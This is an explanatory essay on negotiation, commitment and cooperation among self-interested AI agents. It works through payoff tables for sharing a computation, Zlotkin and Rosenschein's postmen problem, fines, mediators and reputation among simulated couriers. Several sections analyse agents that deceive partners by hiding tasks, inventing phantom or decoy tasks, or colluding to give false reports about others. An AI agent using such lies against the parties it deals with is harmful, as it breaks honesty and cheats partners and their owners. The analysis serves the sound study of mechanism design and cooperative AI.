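# Negotiation, coordination and commitment among AI agents that can defect

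## Two agents that could share a computation, and why each may hold back

An autonomous agent is a computer program that sets its own goals and can refuse to help another program. Agents working side by side can often gain by dividing a job and sharing what they find, as two students with the same reading list can each read half and exchange notes. Computer scientists have studied such arrangements for decades, first as distributed artificial intelligence and later as multi-agent systems and cooperative AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists trading assets worth millions of dollars and advising commanders in battle among the tasks that groups of AI agents already do.

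Agents with separate goals can gain from one another only if they meet three conditions. They must agree on who does what, though each may overstate its workload to get the lighter share. Each must be able to trust the other to reveal its results. And each must keep to the agreement, even when it might do better by breaking it.

Early research avoided these problems by assuming that agents were helpful, which left technical questions such as how to divide a task and which messages to send. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped this "benevolent agent" assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985) and studied what agents with different goals could gain by exchanging offers and promises. In *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (1996), Luck and d'Inverno objected that much existing work still defined cooperation only in terms of agents predisposed to adopt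 the goals of others.

In Luck and d'Inverno's account, a goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about, and a motivation, or motive, is the standing preference that gives rise to its goals. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) illustrates the difference with a factory robot that has motives of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars, but when its power runs low, it may drop the tyres and generate the goal of recharging. Such a robot adopts another agent's goal only if doing so serves its own motives, so the 1996 paper reserves the word "cooperation" for parties that could refuse. In this sense, a user cooperates with a secretary, who can withdraw help at any point, but not with a computer terminal.

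D'Inverno and Luck (2012) concede that benevolent agents make interaction simple, but they consider such systems limited and think the real value of multi-agent systems lies in agents that decide for themselves whether to engage. Such agents are also hard to avoid, because agents work for different people and firms, and one that serves its owner faithfully takes on the owner's conflicts. Hammond and colleagues observe that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

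### What each agent stands to gain

Suppose two agents, A and B, each need the results of the same two long calculations. An agent gains 10 points from holding both results, loses 4 for each one it computes, and loses nothing by copying a finished one. An agent that works alone therefore ends with 10 − 8 = 2. A and B notice that they are about to duplicate each other's work, so they agree to compute one result each and swap.

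They are also competitors. The agent that finishes first gains 3, and the other loses 3. When it is time to swap, each agent has computed its half and can either reveal its result to the other or withhold it. Each chooses without seeing what the other does.

If both reveal, each does one computation and they finish together, so neither collects the 3 and each ends with 10 − 4 = 6. If A withholds while B reveals, A has both results after doing only one computation and finishes first, which gives it 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. B should still compute the result it is missing, since doing so uses another 4 but gains 10. It will then have done both computations and finished second, which leaves it with 10 − 8 − 3 = −1. If both withhold, each does both computations and they finish together, so each ends with 10 − 8 = 2, the same as without any agreement.

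In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B reveals | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals | 6, 6 | −1, 9 |
| A withholds | 9, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B reveals, A gets 6 by revealing and 9 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by revealing and 2 by withholding. Withholding its result gives A 3 more in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice, the best one whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 2, although each would get 6 if both revealed.

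This outcome is also the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both withhold, an agent that switched to revealing would fall from 2 to −1. If both reveal, either could rise from 6 to 9 by switching to withholding, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. To defect is to take the benefit of joint work without doing one's own part, here by withholding. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

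A's only reason to withhold is the race, since it has already computed its half and withholding saves it no work. Without the prize for finishing first, A would get 6 if B revealed and 2 if B withheld, whatever A did, so it would have no reason either to withhold or to reveal. But a prize of only 0.1 would make withholding dominant again. By withholding, A gains 3 and B loses 7, of which 3 comes from losing the race and 4 from repeating a computation that A has already finished.

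Swapping in turn doesn't help either. If A hands over its result first, B gets 6 by handing over its own and 9 by keeping it, so B keeps it. A can foresee this, so it keeps its result too.

The two agents in the example have a common interest in avoiding duplicate work, but their interests conflict because each wants to win. Such mixtures are common. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each, classified only by how each player ranks the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have at least some interest in common.

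### The same job with a different motive

The agents in the first table are selfish, in the sense that they care only about the results, the cost of computing and the race. A selfish agent does better by withholding, whatever its partner does. But payoffs depend on motives, and an agent could have other motives.

Suppose that A's motives make it averse to exploiting a partner that has kept its side of the agreement, and that this aversion is worth 4. If A withholds from a partner that reveals, it still gets its 9, but it loses 4 and ends with 5. The other entries stay as they were. In particular, A loses nothing by withholding from a partner that also withholds. If B has the same motives, the table becomes:

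| | B reveals | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

Changing one payoff for each agent has turned the game into an assurance game, in which cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates and defecting is best if it defects. A now prefers revealing to a partner that reveals, by 6 to 5, but still prefers withholding from a partner that withholds, by 2 to −1, so neither choice is dominant. An agent with these motives is a conditional cooperator. The aversion has to be greater than the 3 an agent gains by withholding from a partner that reveals. With an aversion of only 2, the exploiter would still get 7 rather than 6, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

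The assurance game has two equilibria: both agents reveal, or both withhold. Neither agent gains by switching alone, so better motives make the good outcome possible but not certain. A conditional cooperator takes a risk by revealing, and with these payoffs the risk is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will reveal too.

Even if A learns that B is a conditional cooperator, B may not know the same about A. If B thinks A is selfish, B will withhold as a precaution, and A, expecting this, will withhold too. So A also needs to know that B knows A's motives, and B needs to know that A knows this. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even common knowledge of motives does not guarantee sharing, because mutual sharing and mutual withholding are both still equilibria. Dafoe and colleagues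 make this point about the stag hunt, the classic assurance game, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The hunters may understand each other's payoffs perfectly and still need some way to coordinate on the stag.

### Failures of information and failures of commitment

The two tables show two different reasons why a swap might fail, a distinction familiar from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with rational leaders ever fight, given that both sides suffer losses in war and that some settlement should therefore exist which both prefer. He argued that an explanation has to show what keeps states from reaching that settlement, and that it isn't enough to say nothing stops them from using force. He found two mechanisms that meet this requirement. First, states have private information about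 their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, they may be unable to commit to a bargain that one of them would later want to break. He allowed for a third possibility, a dispute over something indivisible, but found it less convincing because side payments are usually possible.

Dafoe and colleagues apply the same division to artificial agents. For any failed swap, one can ask whether the agents would have gone through with it if they had known everything about each other. Two selfish agents would not. In the prisoner's dilemma each already knows the other's payoffs, so more talk or better understanding would change nothing, and their failure is one of commitment. Two conditional cooperators that mistake each other for selfish agents fail because they lack information, and learning the truth would at least make 6 each possible.

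Asking an agent whether it is a conditional cooperator may reveal little, because a selfish agent will make the same claim as an honest one. The selfish agent gets 9 if its partner believes the claim and only 2 if the partner withholds. Dafoe and colleagues are more hopeful about talk in the stag hunt, where a player that announces "Stag" and convinces its partner has good reason to follow through. In their version, a player that hunts hare gets the same payoff whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying. In the running example, by contrast, even a conditional cooperator that has decided to withhold out of caution would like its partner to expect a fair swap, because it gets 5 if its partner reveals and 2 if its partner withholds.

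Negotiating over who does which part of the work raises the same difficulty. Suppose one result takes 6 units of effort to compute and the other takes 2. The agent with the easier part then ends with 8 and its partner with 4. Both do better than the 2 they would get alone, but each wants the easier part, and an agent has a reason to exaggerate how much effort its computation takes if only it knows the true amount. Hammond and colleagues warn that progress in AI may not remove such failures by default, since they stem from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

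Commitment calls for a different remedy. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is either impossible or significantly costly. It is credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. A selfish agent's bare promise to reveal is not credible, because at the time of the swap breaking it brings 9 and keeping it brings 6. If A somehow binds itself to reveal no matter what, B withholds and collects 9, leaving A with −1. If A instead binds itself to reveal if and only if B reveals, B can no longer get 9. B gets 6 by revealing and 2 by withholding, so it reveals. Dafoe and colleagues show in this way that a conditional commitment by one player resolves the prisoner's dilemma, whereas an unconditional one does not.

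The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in practice than in theory, and Dafoe and colleagues note that a solution to one can often substitute for a solution to the other. If B knows that A is a conditional cooperator, A's promise to answer a fair swap with a fair swap is credible without enforcement, because A prefers 6 to 5. If something binds A to the swap, B need not care about A's motives. Knowing each other's motives doesn't help two selfish agents, because it makes each more certain that the other will withhold.

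What, then, has to be in place before two agents that are free to defect can rationally reveal? Researchers have given five main answers.

- Good rules can make motives irrelevant: if an authority charges any agent more than 3 for withholding, even a selfish one does better to reveal.
- Repeated dealings are enough, because an agent that withholds today may lose the gains from tomorrow's swaps.
- Designers should give the agents a shared goal, so that neither cares which of them finishes first, or a shared design, so that each can expect the other to choose as it does.
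- The agents must know each other's motives, and each must know that the other knows, since a conditional cooperator cannot otherwise tell a partner from an exploiter.
- The agents must be able to read each other's programs, so that each can make its own cooperation depend on what the other's code will do.

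## The view that good rules make motives irrelevant

An authority that can charge agents for withholding their results does not have to find out what those agents are like. Similarly, a pollution tax gives a company a reason to pollute less whether or not its managers care about clean air. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, use this comparison to explain what they call social engineering for machines. The aim is to write the rules of an encounter so that purely self-interested agents still act in ways that suit everyone.

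When the computers of two telephone companies negotiate over sharing traffic, each works for its own company, and neither company can dictate how the other writes its program. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore imagine the companies' representatives meeting in advance to choose a protocol, which specifies which deals the agents can make and how they exchange offers. Each company still chooses its agent's strategy, meaning how the agent behaves within those rules. But if the representatives have a proof that one strategy is the best reply to itself, a company that expects the other to use it has no reason to choose a different one.

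Such rules also cover agents that nobody has examined. Many systems are open to new agents, and a newcomer has the same reason as everyone else to use the recommended strategy. Agents also save effort, because they gain nothing by trying to outguess one another. Other researchers had proposed "social laws" that designers would build into every agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that an agent may do better by breaking such a law when the others obey it, so the approach suits only systems in which one designer controls every agent.

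### The postmen problem

The standard example comes from an earlier paper by Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*. Two postmen, A and B, each have a bag of letters to deliver and must then return to the post office. They can carry any number of letters, so their effort depends only on how far they walk. Before they set out, they may exchange letters, which saves walking if their addresses overlap or lie along the same road.

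The 1996 article generalises this to what it calls a task-oriented domain, which consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function c. For any set of tasks X, c(X) is the lowest cost at which a single agent can do them all. Doing nothing costs nothing, and adding a task never makes a set cheaper. A deal shares out all the tasks afresh. If an agent starts with the tasks T and the deal gives it the tasks D, its utility from the deal is

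c(T) − c(D),

the cost of working alone minus the cost under the deal. If the negotiation fails, each agent does its own tasks and has a utility of zero. A rational agent therefore rejects any deal that gives it less than zero. The agents should also avoid a deal if another would help one of them without hurting the other. The deals that pass both tests make up the negotiation set.

Two of the examples in the 1996 article share a layout. One road leads from the post office to a near address 1 kilometre away, and another leads to a far address 2 kilometres away. Both postmen have letters for both addresses, so each would walk 2 + 4 = 6 kilometres alone. If they split the addresses, the postman who takes the near one walks 2 kilometres and saves 4, while the other walks 4 and saves 2. Each prefers the near address, so they toss a coin for it, and each can expect to save 3 kilometres.

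The postmen may also agree on a lottery with uneven odds, which lets them divide the total saving of 6 in any proportion. They settle the division by making concessions. At each step, both simultaneously propose a deal from the negotiation set, and neither may demand more than before. They agree when one offers the other at least as much as the other asks for. If neither concedes at some step, the negotiation fails.

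To decide who should concede next, Zlotkin and Rosenschein borrow a rule that the economist Zeuthen published in 1930. Each agent works out its willingness to risk a breakdown:

risk = (what it would lose by accepting the other's offer) ÷ (what it would lose if the talks failed).

The agent with the lower risk concedes, and if the two risks are equal, both agents do. Suppose A asks for 5 of the 6 kilometres and offers B 1, while B asks for 4 and offers A 2. A's risk is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 and B's is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so A must concede. A needs to lower its demand only to 4, because both risks are then 0.5 and B must concede too.

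Harsanyi had shown that two agents following this rule reach the deal with the largest product of utilities, the same solution that John Nash derived from a list of conditions for fair bargaining. With 6 kilometres to divide, an equal split gives a product of 3 × 3 = 9, while a split of 4 and 2 gives 8. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that when the agents bargain over lotteries, each does best by following the rule if the other does, so a company could publish that its agent uses it. Without lotteries, an agent can sometimes gain by refusing to concede at the last step. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having both agents choose at random whether to concede there.

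### When lying about tasks pays

This procedure assumes that each postman knows which letters the other has. If they don't, they can begin by declaring their letters, but then either can lie. A postman can hide a letter, invent a phantom letter that it cannot produce, or invent a decoy that it can write on the spot if asked for it.

Suppose A hides its letter for the near address. A now appears to face a walk of only 4 kilometres, so it would save nothing by going to the far address. The only split that helps both postmen is for A to go to the near address and B to the far one, which appears to save each of them 2 kilometres. A delivers its hidden letter on the trip, so it walks 2 kilometres instead of 6 and actually saves 4, whereas it could have expected to save 3 by telling the truth.

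Suppose instead that A declares both its letters and claims a third, for an address 3 kilometres beyond the near one. The round trip is 8 kilometres, more than B's own letters require, so B won't go. A therefore has to take that road, and it agrees to deliver B's near letter on the way, which leaves B with the far address. But A turns round at the near address and again saves 4 kilometres. B never finds out, whether the invented letter is a phantom or a decoy, because A was supposed to deliver it itself.

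All three lies no longer help the liar if the postmen use all-or-nothing deals, in which a lottery sends one of them on the entire round while the other stays behind. They bargain only over the odds. If both tell the truth, the odds are even, and each expects to save 3 kilometres as before. If A hides its near letter, it gets better odds and has only a one-in-three chance of making the round. But whenever B makes the round, A must still walk 2 kilometres to deliver the hidden letter. A therefore expects to walk (1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 2) = 3.33 kilometres, so it saves 2.67 on average instead of 3.

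If A uses a decoy for the outlying address, it appears to have 12 kilometres to walk alone, and the combined round is also 12. Dividing the apparent saving equally gives A a three-in-four chance of making the round. A skips the outlying address but still expects to walk 4.5 kilometres, saving only 1.5. A phantom letter is even riskier, because there is a one-in-four chance that B makes the round and asks for a letter that does not exist.

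| What A declares | A's saving if they split the addresses | A's saving under an all-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3 | 3 |
| Near letter hidden | 4 | 2.67 |
| Phantom letter added | 4 | B discovers the lie one time in four |
| Decoy letter added | 4 | 1.5 |

All-or-nothing deals have their own drawbacks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that dividing the letters may get them delivered sooner, which matters if both postmen must wait until the last letter arrives. All-or-nothing deals also require a lottery that neither postman can rig.

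Whether lying generally benefits an agent depends on how the costs of tasks combine. The 1996 article distinguishes three classes of domain, each contained in the one before.

- In a **subadditive** domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen problem qualifies because a postman can always make one round after another. It would not qualify if the postmen could finish anywhere. Two addresses 1 kilometre from the office in opposite directions would then cost 1 each but 3 together.
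- In a **concave** domain, extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If Y contains X, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Database searches that share intermediate results are concave, and so is the postmen problem on roads without loops.
- In a **modular** domain, the only saving comes from tasks that the two sets have in common: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Sending faxes is modular if each connection has a fixed price and carries any number of pages.

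*A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) reports that no lie pays in concave domains under all-or-nothing deals. Their proof for decoys starts with the costs a and b of A's and B's own tasks, and the cost t of doing them all together. If both agents are honest, they save a + b − t in total and get half each. If A adds decoys, its apparent cost rises to a′ and the apparent combined cost rises to t′. Because the domain is concave, the decoys add no more to the combined cost than to A's own, so t′ − t ≤ a′ − a. B's share is then (a′ + b − t′)/2, which is at least as much as before. The agents still cannot save more than a + b − t in total, because one of them has to do all the real tasks, so A cannot gain by adding decoys.

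An agent gains nothing by hiding tasks, even in domains that are merely subadditive. The liar gets better odds in the lottery, but it has to do the hidden tasks itself whenever its partner makes the round, and this extra work is at least as great as the work the better odds save. Inventing phantom tasks doesn't help there either, if the penalty for a discovered lie is large enough.

Decoys are the exception. When roads form loops, the postmen problem is no longer concave, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which an agent gains from a decoy even under an all-or-nothing deal. A needs 6 kilometres for its own letters, B needs 4, and the combined round takes 7. If both are honest, each expects to save 1.5 kilometres, and A makes the round with probability 9/14, or 64 per cent. If A adds a decoy letter to an address that it could pass on its own round without walking further, but that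 lengthens the combined round to 9 kilometres, its chance of making the round drops to 11/18, or 61 per cent. When A makes the round, it skips the decoy and walks only 7 kilometres, so it expects to walk 7 × 11/18 = 4.28 kilometres and save 1.72. B expects to save only 0.5. On average, the decoy saves A another 0.22 kilometres and makes B walk 1 kilometre more.

A does not need to know B's letters to do this. The agent whose tasks take more work makes the round more than half the time, and inflating the combined work brings the odds closer to even. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent that knows only that its own tasks take more work than the other's can always construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

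The shared computation from the running example would be a modular domain if there were no race. Both agents need exactly the same results, so the only saving comes from not duplicating work, and that saving is worth 4 to each agent.

But the theory leaves out the race, because it assumes that an agent wants only to reduce its own costs. The results depend on this assumption about motives. Hiding the near letter under an all-or-nothing deal lowers A's saving from 3 to 2.67 and B's from 3 to 2. An agent that cared only about its own walking would not tell this lie, but a competitor would if it valued each kilometre of advantage over B at more than half a kilometre of walking. The theory also assumes that the costs of tasks are known, whereas in haggling over a price each side hides what the goods are worth to it.

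### Awarding tasks and leaving contracts

A fair division of work achieves little if the agents ignore it. The 1989 paper assumes that each postman can verify whether the other has kept its promises, and the 1996 article assumes that an outside power can enforce the deal. Other researchers have studied the contracts themselves more closely.

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of computers could hand out tasks without a central controller. A computer with a task to offer acts as its manager and announces to the others what the task is, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle computers compare the announcements they have received and bid for the tasks that suit them. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which may divide the task and become a manager in turn.

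Smith simulated a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Its managers could process data but had no sensors, so they asked sensor stations in their area for bids. Each station bid to the nearest manager, and each manager chose a group of stations that covered its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

In *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, Kraus (2001) points out that the Contract Net includes no incentives because its agents all share a goal. They bid when they can help, and they do their best if they win. Kraus also describes a version for competing agents that deliver goods. The announcement states a maximum price, an agent bids only if that price exceeds its costs, and the winner is paid the amount halfway between the maximum and its bid. This gives a selfish agent a reason to take part, but also a reason to overstate its costs, since raising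 a winning bid raises its payment by half the increase.

Even an honest contractor may later regret a contract. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), Sandholm and Lesser proposed letting either party leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The usual alternative is a contract that lists what happens in every contingency, but in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) they consider this often impractical.

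Suppose A and B have agreed to share the computation, which will bring each 6 points, and neither has started. A then receives an outside offer that it can accept only by abandoning B. With an exit penalty of 4, A leaves only if the offer is worth more than 10. If A leaves, B earns 2 points working alone and collects 4 from A, so it ends with 6, just as it would have if A had stayed. Because the penalty equals B's loss, A leaves only when its gain is larger than the damage it does.

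An agent may exploit the penalty, however. If both A and B have attractive outside offers, each would prefer the other to leave first, because the one that stays is then released from the contract and also collects the penalty. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* gives methods for calculating how long rational agents hold out in this situation. These agents leave only for better offers than they would otherwise demand. Sandholm and Lesser found that the option to leave can still make a contract acceptable to both sides when neither would sign a fully binding one.

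### How large the fine must be

An exit penalty helps an agent that wants to leave before its partner has relied on it. Withholding at the swap itself is a breach of a different kind. Suppose that an authority fines any agent 4 for it. The prisoner's dilemma of the running example becomes:

| | B reveals | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −1 | −2, −2 |

If B reveals, A gets 6 by revealing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by revealing and −2 by withholding. Revealing is now A's best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for any fine above 3. A selfish agent reveals without knowing anything about its partner, so the agents don't need common knowledge of each other's motives.

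The authority has to fine both agents when both withhold. If it acts only when one agent has exploited the other, each agent still gets 2 when both withhold. The payoff table is then the same as in the assurance game between conditional cooperators, and two agents that distrust each other can again end up withholding.

A more serious objection is that the figure of 3 depends on the agents' motives, since it is what each gains by finishing first. Suppose that B values finishing first at 8. By withholding from a partner that reveals, B gets 10 − 4 + 8 = 14, or 10 after a fine of 4, compared with 6 for revealing. B therefore withholds and pays the fine. A, which trusted the rule, gets −1, when it could have got 2 by working alone. To stop B, the fine must exceed 8. The authority must therefore know an upper limit on what any agent could gain by defecting, though not exactly what each agent wants,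 and the agents must have reason to believe that it has set the limit high enough.

Defenders of rules can reply that a generous upper limit is easy to set. If every agent deposits 100 points before the work begins and forfeits them if it withholds, the rule deters any agent that values winning at less than 100. An honest agent gets its deposit back, so it loses little if the deposit is larger than necessary. The authority can also exclude offenders. Each later swap is worth 4 to an agent, so an agent excluded from three of them would lose 12. That would deter even a partner that values winning at 8, if it expects those swaps to happen and cannot return under a new name. Kraus describes a group punishment scheme for independent data centres that must decide where to store new data. Each centre first announces its private information, and if the others detect a lie, they punish the liar together.

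The authority could also pass the fine on to the victim, as leveled commitment does. If B withholds and must pay A 7, A ends with −1 + 7 = 6, the same as after a fair swap. A partner that values winning at 8 will still withhold, since 14 − 7 = 7 is more than 6, but A is no worse off, so how much B values winning no longer matters to A. The authority must now estimate A's loss instead of B's gain. Of that loss, 4 points come from having to repeat a computation, which others may be able to check. The other 3 reflect how much A values not losing the race, and A has a reason to exaggerate them.

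Each of these remedies depends on someone noticing the breach. If the authority detects withholding with probability q, the expected fine is q times the stated one, so the stated fine must exceed 3/q. The fine must be above 30 if the authority catches one case in ten, and above 300 if it catches one in a hundred. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume an infinite penalty, which deters any lie with a nonzero chance of discovery. Even that penalty doesn't deter the postman from hiding a letter, because the other postman has no chance of discovering it. A real authority also can't collect more than an agent has deposited.

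Very large fines also hurt honest agents that are fined by mistake. An agent that fails to deliver its result may have withheld it, or its computation may have crashed. Suppose that the authority catches 10 per cent of real breaches but also wrongly fines 2 per cent of honest agents. Withholding then raises the risk of a fine by only 8 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 3/0.08 = 37.5 points to deter it. At that level, honest agents lose an average of 0.75 points to wrongful fines, almost a fifth of the 4 points that they gain from sharing. If the rate of wrongful fines is more than four-sevenths of the rate of correct ones, any fine large enough to deter withholding makes honest agents lose more on average than they gain from sharing, so they do better to stay out.

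An agent may also deliver work that it hasn't done properly. Kraus discusses how a manager can get a contractor to make the right effort without watching it closely. Economists' usual answer is to make the payment depend on whatever the manager can observe. Suppose careful work costs a contractor 4 and always gives a correct result, while careless work costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the manager can check the result but not the effort, it must pay more than 6 for a correct result to make careful work the better choice, even though that work costs only 4. If it can't check the result either, basing payment on the result won't help.

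### Exchange through a third party

Two agents, A and B, can avoid the problem of setting a fine by swapping results through a third party, C. Each gives its result to C, which passes them on only once it has both. If A and B both hand theirs over, each ends with 6. If either holds back, both end with 2, as if they had worked alone.

An agent can no longer gain by withholding, whether it values finishing first at 3, 8 or 800, because withholding never puts it ahead in the race. Only an agent that would give up 4 points to make its partner lose 4 as well might still refuse. This arrangement comes closer to making motives irrelevant than any other considered so far.

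However, C must be able to tell a genuine result from a worthless one. If B submits random numbers and C passes them on, B receives A's result and wins the race, and A's payoff is −1 again. Some results, such as the factors of a large number, are much easier to check than to compute. But if C can check a result only by repeating the computation, checking both uses up 8, which is all that the agents save by sharing. C could check one result in ten and fine agents that cheat, but the fine would have to exceed 30 to deter an agent that values winning at 3, so the designer would again have to guess at motives.

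The agents must also trust C, which could favour one of them or sell their results to someone else, so they now have to consider the third party's motives instead of their partner's. This may still be an improvement, since many pairs of agents can rely on the same well-tested intermediary. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein prefer protocols without a central decision maker, because a central node can become a bottleneck and its failure can bring down the whole system.

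Some researchers give the third party a larger role. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems in which a mediator tries to maximise the agents' total reward and recommends actions, which each agent can follow or ignore. Zhu and colleagues worry that such a mediator may become ineffective when the agents' interests conflict sharply with the common good, and they propose that agents learn to make binding agreements themselves.

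In their scheme, each round has three stages. Every agent first proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, all of them are free to act as they like. In the running example, the two agents get 6 each if both propose to reveal and both commit, and 2 each if the agreement fails and both withhold, the same as with a trustworthy C. Zhu and colleagues prove that under these rules mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so the agents still have to coordinate on the better one.

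The agents learn by trial and error, each trying to maximise its own reward. Many learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment, but in this one an agent also estimates how changing its own proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. The researchers tested a version that added a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. Agents can still reject any proposal that does not benefit them.

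In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When no joint commitment was in force, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. The agents were therefore as selfish as before and cooperated only because of the commitment rule. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. A mediator that maximised the total reward came second.

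Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which one player can gain 2 points only if the other loses 1. No single round offers a deal that benefits both, but when the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each of them 1 point every two rounds. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time. The trained agents refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect, but they accepted plans under which they would defect while the partner cooperated.

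These experiments show that selfish agents can learn which agreements to make. They don't test whether the agents would keep those agreements, because once all the agents have committed, the program running the game carries out their actions and none can back out. Language-model agents working for different firms over the open internet share no environment that could enforce agreements automatically, so someone has to supply the enforcement that their contracts and mediators need.

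## The view that repeated dealings are enough

Two agents that expect to meet again may not need anyone else to enforce their agreement, because each can punish the other by refusing to share next time. On this view, an agent needs to know only its partner's record, not what its partner wants, because a partner that hopes for more exchanges has a reason to keep its agreements.

### How much the next swap must count

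Suppose A and B repeat the shared computation, with two new results to compute each time. Let w be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. If the agents value all rounds equally but their dealings may end at any point, w is the probability that there will be another round. Each agent's rule is to reveal until the other withholds, then withhold for ever.

If both keep to the rule, each gets 6 in every round, which is worth

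6 + 6w + 6w² + … = 6/(1 − w).

An agent that withholds gets 9 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 9 + 2w/(1 − w). Revealing is at least as good if

6/(1 − w) ≥ 9 + 2w/(1 − w).

Multiplying by 1 − w gives 6 ≥ 9 − 7w, so w must be at least 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An agent that breaches gains 3 once and loses 4 in each later round, so the agents need to expect an average of only three-quarters of a further round.

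The agents can follow this rule without knowing each other's motives, but whether it works depends on those motives. If B values winning at v instead of 3, the weight w that it gives the next round must be at least v/(v + 4). For a partner that values winning at 8, w must be at least 2/3. With a weight of 0.9, the threat deters any agent that values winning at 36 or less. The weight also depends on the partner. An agent whose owner will switch it off tomorrow gives the next round no weight, and its partner may not know this.

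Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium, but repetition makes it much less risky to start cooperating. With w = 0.9, following the rule is worth 60 against a partner that also follows it and 17 against one that always withholds. Always withholding is worth 27 and 20 against the same two partners. An agent therefore does better by following the rule if it thinks the chance that its partner will too is more than one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. In a single swap, a conditional cooperator had to be 75 per cent sure.

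The best-known evidence for this view comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62, and a program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a match, but it won the tournaments because it did well with the many programs that were willing to cooperate. In the running example, two tit-for-tat agents deter each other from withholding under the same condition as before, a weight of at least 3/7.

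### Sharing opinions about partners

Axelrod's programs played the same game in every round. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, points out that help between working agents is rarely so regular, because the effort one agent spends and the effort the other saves both vary. An exploiter could do a tit-for-tat agent a small favour and then ask for a large one.

Sen's agents therefore keep a balance with each partner, which is the effort that the partner's help has saved them minus the effort that they have spent helping it. When a partner asks for help, an agent agrees with probability

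1 / (1 + exp[(C − βM − B)/τ]).

Here C is the cost of helping, M is the average cost of the agent's tasks and B is the balance. The constant β sets how generous the agent is to strangers, and τ sets how gradually its willingness falls as the cost rises. With M = 4, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, an agent agrees about 12 per cent of the time to a stranger's request that costs 3.5. If the partner's balance is 3, the agent agrees 88 per cent of the time.

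Sen tested this rule on 100 simulated couriers, each with 500 packages to deliver from a depot along one of four roads. Couriers could help each other by carrying each other's packages. Some followed the rule and others were selfish, asking for help but never giving any. When the reciprocating couriers were cautious (β = 0.5), they finished sooner than the selfish ones unless about 80 per cent or more of the population was selfish. When they were more generous (β = 2), the selfish couriers did better in every mixture, because they could get help from one reciprocator after another.

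Sen then let reciprocators ask all the other couriers about their balances with whoever wanted help. This almost removed the selfish couriers' advantage, until Sen allowed the selfish couriers to lie. Lone liars gave bad reports of couriers that had helped them. Once lone liars made up about half the population, the reciprocators stopped helping one another. An earlier version by Sen, Biswas and Debnath, with the same title, put this threshold at about 35 per cent. Colluding liars also praised one another, and they overwhelmed the reciprocators once they exceeded about 20 per cent of the population. The reciprocators did about 75 per cent more work than if they had never helped anyone.

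The remedy was to count a courier's opinion only if its help had saved the listener more time than it had taken. When half the population colluded in lying, the reciprocators then needed about 1,630 units of time and the liars 1,944. The reciprocators also came out ahead after about 100 deliveries each, compared with about 500 when they relied on their own experience alone. But in a population of 500 couriers, even 500 deliveries were too few, because each reciprocator lost a little to many strangers.

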